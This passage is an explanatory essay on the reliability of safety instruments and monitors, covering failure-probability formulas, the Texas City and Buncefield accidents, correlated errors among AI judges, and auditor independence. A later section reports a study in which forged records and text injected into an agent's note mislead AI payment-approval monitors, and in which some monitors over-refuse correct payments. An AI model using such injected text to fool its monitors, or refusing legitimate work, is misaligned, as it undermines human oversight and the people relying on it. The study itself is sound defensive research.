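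That calculation holds only if someone repairs detected failures quickly. These failures occur at 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and each one disables the channel until it is repaired, unless the plant stops in the meantime. A one-day repair adds about 0.00004. A four-week wait adds 0.0012, which is more than all the undetected failures contribute. If nobody responds to the fault alarm until the next yearly test, the self-test provides no benefit.

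Self-tests can't detect some problems, however good their coverage. A gas detector mounted near the ceiling may work perfectly but be in the wrong place if the gas is heavier than air. A device with the wrong calibration also passes, because it checks its output against the numbers a technician entered. The self-test itself can also fail. If it relies on a reference voltage that the sensor also uses, and the voltage drifts, the sensor and the test shift together and the sensor still passes. Coverage figures don't usually account for these problems, because analysts calculate them from a list of the device's known failures, and being in the wrong place doesn't count as a failure of the device.

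Proof tests can be incomplete as well. Closing a shutdown valve fully stops the plant, so operators often move it part of the way instead. This shows that the valve isn't seized, but not that it would seal. If a routine test every *T*₁ hours finds a share *C* of the failures, and only a full test every *T*₂ hours finds the rest, then

PFD = *C* × λ*T*₁/2 + (1 − *C*) × λ*T*₂/2

With a yearly test that finds 80% of failures and a full test every ten years, the example channel's average probability of failure on demand is about 0.0245. The 20% of failures that the yearly test misses account for more than 70% of that probability.

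### Voting

With several channels, designers must choose how many have to agree before the plant shuts down. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can shut the plant down alone, so protection fails only if both have failed. The probability that both have failed at time *t* is (λ*t*)², and its average over the test interval is (λ*T*)²/3. Two-out-of-three protection fails when any two channels have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the average is three times as high.

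The table uses the same λ and yearly tests. The figures for false shutdowns are based on each channel giving a false signal once in ten years and technicians repairing the channel within a day.

| Channels needed to shut down | Missed emergencies | False shutdowns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One out of one | λ*T*/2 ≈ 0.0088 | One in 10 years |
| One out of two | (λ*T*)²/3 ≈ 0.0001 | One in 5 years |
| Two out of two | λ*T* ≈ 0.0175 | One in about 18,000 years |
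| Two out of three | (λ*T*)² ≈ 0.0003 | One in about 6,000 years |

One-out-of-two voting misses the fewest emergencies, while two-out-of-two misses more than a single channel does. Two-out-of-three misses slightly more than one-out-of-two but causes almost no false shutdowns. Setting the alarm threshold on a probe that monitors an AI model involves a similar trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms.

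The figures in thousands of years and the smallest probabilities are not credible. As with layers of protection, they hold only if the channels fail independently, and even the test schedule makes their failures slightly dependent. Multiplying 0.0088 by itself gives 0.00008, less than the table's 0.0001, because two channels tested on the same day are both most likely to have failed just before the next test. Testing them six months apart lowers the table's figure to about 0.00006.

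### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured another 180 after a crew overfilled a distillation tower while starting up a unit. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes several ways an instrument can be useless.

The tower was 170 feet tall, and its level transmitter covered a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet. One high-level alarm went off when the transmitter read 72%, and a second used a separately wired switch set at 7.9 feet. During the night, the crew filled the tower until the transmitter read 99%, as crews there often did. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on for the rest of the startup, so it couldn't give any further warning. The second alarm did not go off, and nobody noticed. The filling was in effect a proof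 test of the switch with real liquid, ten hours before the explosion, and the switch failed it. The CSB later found the switch's internal parts worn, misaligned and binding.

The day shift resumed pumping at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed. A flow indicator wrongly showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower. Over the next three hours, the level reading fell even though the actual level was rising.

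| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

The transmitter was working. It measured the weight of a body hanging in the liquid, and the body gets lighter as more of it is submerged. Once the body is fully covered, adding liquid doesn't change the reading, which then depends only on the liquid's density. The Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* reported that BP's internal investigators also found the transmitter was fully submerged. A furnace was heating the tower, and hot liquid is less dense, so the reading went down.

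In workshop tests, a submerged transmitter read 100% at a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. The liquid at the base of the tower had a specific gravity of about 0.55 when it overflowed. Dividing 0.55 by 0.705 gives 78%, which matches the last value in the table. Technicians should have calibrated the transmitter for the hot liquid, but its data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process. They also didn't have the data sheet, because it was in an engineer's office.

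A self-test of the electronics would have passed at any point that morning. The reading looked right to the operator at the control board because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. A correct calibration would have kept the display at the top of its scale, which might have made someone suspicious, although this crew was used to seeing the tower nearly full. Showing 158 feet would have required an instrument with a longer range. A sight glass would have let someone check the bottom few feet by eye, but it had been too dirty to read for years.

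When the tower overflowed, the liquid went through relief valves into a drum with its own high-level alarm, which also failed because its float had a hole in it and was full of fluid. Technicians had tested the alarm every six months, usually by pushing the float up with a metal rod. This tested the switch and the wiring but not whether the float would rise with the liquid. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid level instead, which would have revealed the hole. In the formula for incomplete tests, the hole counts among the faults that only a full test finds, and the refinery's routine didn't include a full test. The CSB thought a working alarm might have led the operators to sound the emergency alarm before the explosion, though it would not have prevented the release.

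People at the refinery knew about much of this. Operators had reported that the transmitter and the sight glass needed repair, but supervisors postponed the transmitter repair until after the startup because there wasn't enough time. Maintenance records contained several closed work orders for the silent switch, but workers said they had never completed the repairs. The day before the explosion, technicians had just begun testing the critical alarms when a supervisor told them there was no time for more tests. The same supervisor then initialled the startup procedure to show that the checks were complete, and nothing on the form distinguished this self-report from a test result.

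An earlier safety review had ruled out an overfilled tower as a credible event because the tower had a level transmitter and alarm. Yet the refinery never put them on its list of critical instruments, and the CSB found no record of work on the transmitter in the previous five years. The review had in effect assumed that the instruments had a low probability of failure on demand, but they had not had the testing needed to achieve it.

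### Buncefield

On 11 December of the same year, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London. The vapour exploded just after 6 a.m., injuring more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Britain's Health and Safety Executive and Environment Agency investigated jointly as the Competent Authority for major hazards. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the gauge that staff used to monitor filling did not work, and neither did the independent high-level switch that should have closed the incoming pipelines automatically.

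At 3:05 a.m. the tank's gauge stuck, and by 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. Supervisors relied on the gauge's three alarms to tell them when a tank was getting full, but all three used the stuck reading, so none could sound.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. That is roughly 0.006 failures an hour, nearly 3,000 times the λ in the worked example. The comparison is a little unfair, since staff noticed some of these failures and freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle. But they didn't record the failures consistently, and the operations manager didn't know how often they happened. An engineer who relied on a typical failure rate would have greatly overestimated this gauge's reliability.

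A frozen level reading on a filling tank is fairly easy to detect by comparing it with the flow, but the supervisors had no display of the flow in that pipeline. The Competent Authority says later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a similar check that was already installed, in which the operator entered the intended movement and the software compared it with the actual one, but says it was not set up correctly for this tank. On either account, the software provided no diagnostic coverage for this fault that night.

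The independent switch failed because of the lever used to test it without filling the tank. The switch worked normally when the lever was horizontal. Raising the lever set off the alarm, as a rising tank lid would. Lowering it disabled the switch on this tank, and was useful only when the same model served as a low-level switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the contractor that installed the switch didn't fit it, apparently thinking it was there to prevent tampering. After each test, the lever could therefore be left down or fall down by itself.

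Each test could therefore give a true result and leave the switch disabled afterwards. The formula λ*T*/2 assumes that a device works when the tester walks away. If there is a probability *p* that the test itself leaves it disabled, the figure becomes roughly

PFD = *p* + λ*T*/2

Testing more often shrinks the second term but not the first. With *p* at just 0.01, the example channel's value rises from 0.0088 to about 0.019, and no test interval can bring it below 0.01. Reducing the first term requires a change to the design or the procedure. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

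At Buncefield, operators' self-reports were better evidence than the test results. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, notes that maintenance tests showed the switch to be working while operating staff said it wasn't. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because he or his colleagues no longer trusted the gauge. The site had no effective way to act on these reports.

### Human operators as their own instruments

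The supervisors at Buncefield worked 12-hour shifts, and with overtime some reached 84 hours in a week. The Competent Authority treated this as part of the pressure on them and did not attribute the overflow to fatigue. Sites that run such shifts often rely on people to notice when they are too tired to work safely. This is a self-test, and the fatigue it misses can be measured.

In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) studied sleep loss in 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. In the main experiment, they randomly assigned participants to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for 14 nights. In a second experiment, participants went three nights without sleep. Both took place in a laboratory, where staff could make sure nobody napped. This mattered because earlier studies had disagreed, and those that found little harm had not kept their subjects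 under laboratory control to rule out extra sleep and caffeine.

The participants repeatedly rated how sleepy they felt and took tests of attention, memory and mental speed. In one of these tests, they pressed a button as soon as a signal appeared, and the researchers counted lapses, meaning responses that took longer than half a second.

In the groups allowed four or six hours of sleep a night, performance kept getting worse over the two weeks, and it declined faster with less sleep. By the end, the deficits were as large as those after up to two nights without sleep. Sleepiness ratings went up at first but rose only slightly over the following days, and they did not differ significantly between the four-hour and six-hour groups. Van Dongen and colleagues concluded that the participants were largely unaware of how impaired they were becoming.

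In their statistical model, lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours a day. If the time in bed was all sleep, the six-hour group built up about 2.2 excess hours a day, or 30 over the two weeks, and the four-hour group built up about 58 over the same period. Although the four-hour group's total was nearly twice as large, the ratings did not reliably distinguish the two groups. As a self-test, feeling sleepy detects a sudden loss of sleep but is poor at detecting a slow build-up. It may also be unreliable because people judge their own alertness with the same brain that is tired.

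This evidence has limits, partly because the groups were small. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a company's summary of the study, reports that 35 people took part in the two-week experiment, or about a dozen per group, so the study could have missed a real difference in the ratings. The question asked also matters. Someone who gets used to a level of sleepiness may honestly rate it as moderate, and a person asked to predict their own reaction times might assess themselves more accurately than one asked how sleepy they feel.

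Recordings of brain activity during sleep, however, did no better than the participants' ratings. Slow waves, which usually indicate a need for sleep, changed at the start of the sleep restriction and then hardly at all, while the lapses kept increasing. The recordings did not depend on anything the participants said, but they measured the wrong quantity for this purpose. The reaction-time test tracked the problem because it measured performance directly.

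The laboratory may have made self-assessment look more reliable than it would be at work, because the volunteers had no obvious reason to hide their tiredness. The Buncefield supervisors had resisted hiring another colleague because they would have lost overtime pay, and admitting they were too tired for a shift could also have cost them money.

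## When separate monitors fail together

Two channels that are tested once a year and can each shut down a plant would miss only about one emergency in 10,000 if they failed independently. In practice, the same factory often makes both channels and the same technician calibrates them, so a bad batch or a misread instruction can disable both. Engineers call the failure of two or more channels for one shared reason a *common-cause failure*. A shared technician is harder to spot than a shared sensor because only the sensor appears on a drawing of the system.

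### The beta factor

The simplest allowance for common causes is the *beta factor*, β, which is the share of a channel's failures that hit its partner too. Take two channels from the earlier voting example, tested yearly, so that λ*T* is 0.0175 for each. If β is 0.1, one failure in ten disables both channels. The other nine-tenths still happen separately. A shared failure removes all the protection at once, just as a failure would in a plant with a single channel, so it adds a term like the one for a single channel:

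PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2 ≈ 0.00008 + 0.00088 ≈ 0.001

The pair is now about ten times more likely to fail on demand, and more than 90% of that probability comes from the shared cause. The table gives the same calculation for other arrangements, assuming that a shared cause disables every channel.

| Channels needed to shut down | Missed emergencies if independent | Missed emergencies if β = 0.1 |
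| --- | --- | --- |
| One out of one | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.00096 |
| One out of three | 0.000001 | 0.00088 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |

If channels failed independently, adding a third to a one-out-of-two arrangement would make it about 75 times less likely to miss an emergency. With a beta factor of 0.1, meaning that a tenth of failures disable every channel at once, the improvement is about 9%. Under that condition, no number of channels can make the plant more than ten times less likely to miss an emergency than a single channel would. Two-out-of-three voting looks like a better use of the third channel, because it prevents most false shutdowns and, once common causes dominate, misses hardly more emergencies than one-out-of-two.

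Beta factors are hard to measure because joint failures are rare, so safety engineers usually estimate them with a structured checklist. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 gives expected values of about 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design. A plant can lower β by buying the channels from different makers or having different people maintain them. Testing twice as often also helps, because it halves the shared term. But the test can itself be the common cause. At Buncefield, a test lever could leave the high-level switch disabled, and a technician who misunderstood it would probably have left a second switch of the same model in the same state.

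### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Adding a second copy of a part works well against wear, because two copies seldom wear out at the same time, but not against design mistakes, which every copy contains from the start. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* makes this distinction and warns that the benefits of redundant hardware don't automatically carry over to software.

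*N-version programming* is an attempt to get those benefits anyway. Several programmers or teams separately write a program to the same specification, the computers run all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, safety-critical systems were using pairs of programs. The Airbus A310 had two for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. Both designs work as long as the two programs don't make the same mistake on the same input.

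*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. An earlier experiment had used the same problem, so Knight and Leveson could remove ambiguities from the specification beforehand. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

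The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, but on some inputs eight versions failed at once. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs if failures were independent, but they did so on 1,255. The embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle notes that Knight and Leveson's own statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

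Twenty-one of the programmers also estimated the reliability of their own version, at between 0.75 and 1.0, and most of the versions were more reliable than estimated. Even perfect estimates would not have revealed the overlap in failures, because a programmer had no way of knowing which inputs made someone else's version fail. The researchers found the overlap only by running all the versions on the same inputs.

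The result has limitations. Knight and Leveson counted a version as failing if any of the 241 results was wrong, so two versions could fail together without giving the same wrong answer. Comparing their full outputs would have exposed some of the faults. Students wrote the versions, and Shape of Code says later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates. All the versions came from one specification, which may have led the students into the same mistakes.

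Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recently repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust. They got no second attempt at programs that failed the acceptance test. Shape of Code gives the number of inputs, again out of a million, on which at least two programs failed.

| Programs | Expected if independent | Actual |
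| --- | --- | --- |
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs seem to have failed less often than the students', but when they failed, they often failed together. In Pascal and Rust, there were about 70 times as many joint failures as expected if failures were independent. The nearly identical counts in the three languages suggest that changing the language did little to diversify the mistakes.

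### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee explained how people who never meet can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen author's program fails on input *x*. This is the *difficulty function*. Averaged over all inputs, it gives the failure rate *p* of a typical program. If two authors work with no contact at all, both programs fail on a particular input with probability θ(*x*)², and averaging that over all inputs gives

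P(both fail) = average of θ² = *p*² + variance of θ

Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive and two programs fail together with probability greater than *p*², even though their failures on any single input are independent.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard enough that half of all programmers get them wrong, and no one gets the rest wrong. One program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they fail together on 0.25%, which is 100 times more often. Adding the second program still halves the failure rate, but multiplying the two failure rates would have suggested a reduction by a factor of 200.

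The student experiment provides some evidence for this. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to authors who use different methods, with a separate difficulty function for each method. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is small if different inputs are hard for the two methods and can be negative. So the number of people who checked something matters less than whether their methods miss different problems. For instance, a second reviewer using the same checklist will probably overlook whatever the checklist leaves out.

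### What another reviewer adds

The same reasoning applies to reviewers who look for faults in someone else's work. If each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each miss a fraction *p* of faults, they both miss a fraction *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 for independent reviewers and 1 for reviewers who always miss the same faults. The last term corresponds to the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. With *p* = 0.1, the share of faults that both miss is 1% if the reviewers are independent and 5.5% if ρ is 0.5.

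Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this approach to an AI agent and an AI auditor that checks it, as part of a proposal for grading how independent an audit is. The faults that matter here are those the agent has already missed. An auditor with *p* = 0.1 catches 90% of all faults, but with a correlation of 0.5 it catches only 45% of the ones the agent missed, because it also misses the other 55% (0.055 ÷ 0.1). An auditor's overall score on a test set can therefore greatly exaggerate how much it adds.

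If the miss rates differ, say *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

For miss rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss a fault is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08, four times the figure for independent reviewers. The correlation can't reach 1 here, because the share of faults that both reviewers miss can't exceed the 10% that the better one misses. This limits ρ to about 0.67.

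For a larger panel, a formula from survey sampling gives the *effective number* of reviewers:

*n*ₑ = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent reviewers whose average verdict would vary as much as the panel's. Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no panel with that correlation is equivalent to more than two. As with the beta factor, adding reviewers soon stops helping, and only lowering the correlation makes much difference.

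### Errors that AI models share

Developers often use one language model, called a *judge*, to check another's work. Those who worry about a judge's blind spots commonly add judges from other companies. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models guessing at random among them would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As companies improve their models, the models may therefore become worse at checking each other.

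Some of that agreement is less worrying than it sounds. A question may have one wrong option that both people and models tend to choose. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case the best models are marked wrong for agreeing on the correct answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for popular wrong options in a study of 38 newer models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly models tend to converge on the same wrong answer to each question, and counted only agreement beyond that. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

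The researchers also measured how similar two models' writing was by compressing their answers to unrelated prompts together, since texts that share patterns compress into a smaller file. The pairs in the most similar fifth averaged about 0.17 on the shared-error scale, and those in the least similar fifth about 0.09. So the models still made the same mistakes more often than chance, but the effect was much smaller than the raw 60% suggests. The link between writing and errors was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for the models' ability and for similarity in meaning. Comparing writing might still help someone choose between judges whose inner workings are secret.

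Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

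The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

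Mixing companies helped little in this study. Pairs of judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy. Human panels did better, and ten people were worth between four and six independent votes on the three datasets Kohli tested. But that comparison favours the humans, because people from the same pool had supplied the correct answers.

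Studies differ on how much a new family adds. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online retail, measured 21 judge configurations and found an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes and outperformed each of its members. A second family can therefore add more than another version of the first, although both studies ended up with fewer than three effective votes.

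Models acting as judges may also favour answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families chose between pairs of answers, giving 9,312 judgments. After correction for answer quality, each family favoured its own models' answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. This is a particular problem for monitoring, because a judge from the agent's own family would tend to err in the agent's favour.

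Asking a model the same question again is a form of self-test, but it too can miss shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong, and when models from the two companies shared a wrong answer, they usually gave it with high consistency. The sample was small, and not every comparison was statistically significant.

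Pairwise correlations are also not enough to determine how often a whole panel will miss a fault, which a plant or company may want to know. Ghanem and Al-Bander show this with two models of reviewers who each miss 10% of faults and have a pairwise correlation of 0.44, roughly the figure for Kohli's judges. In one model, no reviewer can detect about 4.6% of faults, and misses on the rest are independent. In the other, faults range smoothly from easy to hard, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory allows.

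| Number of reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if difficulty varies smoothly | All miss, if some faults defeat everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 0.9% | 4.6% |

The two correlated models give the same predictions for one or two reviewers, so data on pairs can't distinguish them. For nine reviewers, their predictions differ by a factor of five. To tell the models apart, researchers need to know how often three or more reviewers miss the same fault, which the pairwise averages reported in most studies don't show.

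When misses are fairly rare, ρ and β are close in value, so AI panels can be compared with industrial equipment. Using a model in which some faults are missed by all judges, Ghanem and Al-Bander get a beta factor of about 0.46 for the judges, roughly ten times the top of the IEC 61508 range. They treat this as an upper bound and note that grading short texts differs from auditing an agent. Even a value several times lower would be poor by the standards of a shutdown system.

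### Monitors that read different evidence

The judges in these studies all worked from the same material, whereas a plant's instruments often measure different things, such as pressure and temperature. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested AI monitors that each read separate evidence.

In the study, an AI agent proposes to pay a supplier, and monitors must approve the payment before it goes through. Three records can each confirm the account number and the amount: the supplier's emailed invoice, the company's own vendor record and the supplier's web portal. Zanolini ran each of four small language models from different developers separately on each record, which made twelve monitors. Each monitor saw the request, the proposed payment, the agent's note justifying it, and one record. The suppliers and payments were fictional.

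The simulated attacker could tamper with one record, which four of the monitors read, or put misleading text in the agent's note, which all twelve read. In some attacks the goal was to get a fraudulent payment approved, and in others it was to get a correct payment blocked. Wrongly blocked payments matter because operators will soon switch off a monitoring system that refuses too much legitimate work.

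Zanolini *pre-registered* the main tests, fixing the predictions and pass marks before he collected the data. In a pilot, he used a single list for all the groups of monitors that failed together, and by the criterion set in advance, no approval rule could handle them. But the groups that wrongly approved payments looked quite different from those that wrongly blocked them. He therefore wrote new predictions for each kind of error and tested them on 6,560 new cases.

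When a record was forged, the monitors that wrongly approved the fraud were exactly those that read that record. A forged invoice misled all four models that read the invoice, regardless of developer, but none of the monitors that read other records. The design guarantees part of this, since a forged record can't mislead a monitor that never sees it. It is more informative that the forgeries misled all four model families, and that text in the agent's note, which every monitor read, never reliably got a fraud approved.

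Text in the note could make up to ten of the twelve monitors block a correct payment, whichever record they were reading. The number that did so depended mainly on how readily each model followed instructions hidden in the material it was checking.

These patterns make vote counts hard to rely on. A forged record can produce four approvals for a fraud, so a safe threshold has to be at least five. But an attack on a correct payment may leave it with only two approvals. Weighting the votes helps somewhat. Zanolini's alternative is to approve a payment if the monitors in favour have read at least two different records. This rule can pass a payment with two approvals and still reject one with four approvals from monitors that all read the same invoice.

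On attacks not used to tune the rules, the two-record rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, the best voting rule blocked 7.4%, and a simple majority vote blocked 57%. The two-record rule and the best voting rule let through the same share of frauds, about one in 1,000. These percentages include payments under attack, so they are not estimates for an ordinary day. The two-record rule's advantage shrank in a harder check, where the tuning data left out the attacks aimed at one of the model families. In three of the four versions of that check, the advantage fell below 5 percentage points, which Zanolini had set beforehand as the smallest worthwhile difference.

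The twelve monitors failed the pre-registered worst-case test. It required that, after any blocking attack, the monitors still approving correct payments read at least two different records between them. One attack made ten monitors refuse correct payments, and the two that still approved both read the invoice. A forged invoice could make the same two monitors approve a fraudulent payment. A rule based only on which monitors approved cannot distinguish these cases, so it must either pay the fraud or block the correct payment. Zanolini reported this as a negative result for the twelve monitors, under the terms he had set in advance.

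He had also pre-registered a version with a thirteenth monitor, a *rule engine*, which is an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields with the vendor record. Persuasive text doesn't affect it. With the rule engine added, the same attack left approvals from readers of two records, and the thirteen monitors passed the worst-case test. The two-record rule then blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best voting rule.

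A forged vendor record fools a rule engine just as it does a model. An attacker who forged that record and also got every model to refuse could still block correct payments. Zanolini calculates that surviving such an attack would take three rule engines, each checking a separate, independent record. He concedes that if all the records were structured, those three programs could do the whole job without AI. Language models are useful when the evidence is an email or a web page, or when the question is whether a payment makes sense at all.

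Larger models made the same kind of mistake on forged evidence. In tests he had not pre-registered, Zanolini gave some of the pilot's cases to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model approved the fraud when it read a record containing the attacker's details and refused when it read a different record. The three models were much harder to talk into blocking payments, and only one such attack succeeded in these cases. But most of those attacks had been written for the small models, and only Opus faced a serious attempt to tailor them to it.

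Opus had a different weakness. In a later test, it refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice email looked tampered with, while the other two refused none. The two-record rule can tolerate refusals like these because they come only from monitors reading the suspicious record.

The study covers one artificial task, with records that Zanolini made independent, but real records may not be. If a clerk copies the account number from a supplier's invoice into the vendor record, a false number will appear in both, and a rule that counts them as two sources will approve the payment.

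## Who owns the instrument and who checks it

Zanolini's rule for approving payments works as long as an attacker can tamper with only one record. A company that owns all the records and the instruments that produced them can tamper with any of them. Technical independence keeps a fault in the monitored system from corrupting a reading, but it doesn't protect the reading from the people who install, pay for, maintain and read the instrument, who may want it to show a particular result.

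A sensor in a power station's chimney may share no parts with the furnace controls, but the station's staff can still calibrate it to read low or feed it diluted gas. They can also leave the worst hours out of the report, which makes the record false even though the sensor is accurate. Anyone who checks how a quantity becomes a reading therefore also has to ask who could change the result at each step and whether they would gain from it.

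### Auditors hired by the factories they inspect

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that tested whether this arrangement distorted the reports.

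Researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new auditing system and left the rest under the old one. Plants in the new system no longer chose their own auditors, who were instead assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate technical staff repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

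The researchers also had measurements repeated at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors had therefore reported at most about one in eight violators. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so the difference did not come from better people or equipment. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. The trial changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee and the repeat measurements at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

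### Power plants that run their own monitors

Chinese coal power plants are responsible for running the continuous monitors in their chimneys. In July 2014, tougher limits on sulphur dioxide took effect for existing plants. Most had to stay below 200 milligrams per cubic metre of gas, but plants in "key regions" around the largest cities had to stay below 50. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the monitors' readings with NASA satellite data, which the plants could not adjust.

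The monitors showed concentrations falling by an average of 13.9% when the limits took effect. The satellite data broadly agreed where the limit was looser. In the key regions, where it was tighter, the monitors showed large reductions that the satellite data did not confirm.

Falsified readings would produce this pattern, since plants facing the strictest limit had the most to gain from them, but there are other explanations. The satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide over a patch of ground at least 13 by 24 kilometres, including gas from nearby steelworks and, in big cities, from many other sources. It also responds to the total amount of gas, whereas a chimney monitor measures concentration. Extra air in the chimney lowers the concentration even if just as much sulphur dioxide escapes. Regulators correct for this with an oxygen reading, but that reading also comes from the plant's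 equipment.

The Gujarat evidence is stronger, because there the second measurement covered the same chimney and the same pollutant.

### A car that recognized the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests on accurate equipment. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University put portable analysers in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had met the limit on a laboratory test bench.

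The university team didn't claim to know why. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and issued a software update, but the update made little difference when California's regulator retested the cars. The regulators then declined to certify the next year's models without a proper explanation, and the company admitted installing a *defeat device*. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, software used steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect whether the car was on a test bench. The car ran its full emission controls during tests but weakened them on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. The notice covered about 482,000 cars.

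A clean car and a rigged one would both pass the laboratory test, so a pass was as uninformative as the valve light at Three Mile Island. The remedy was a test that the car could not distinguish from normal driving. A more accurate analyser or a more honest technician would not have helped.

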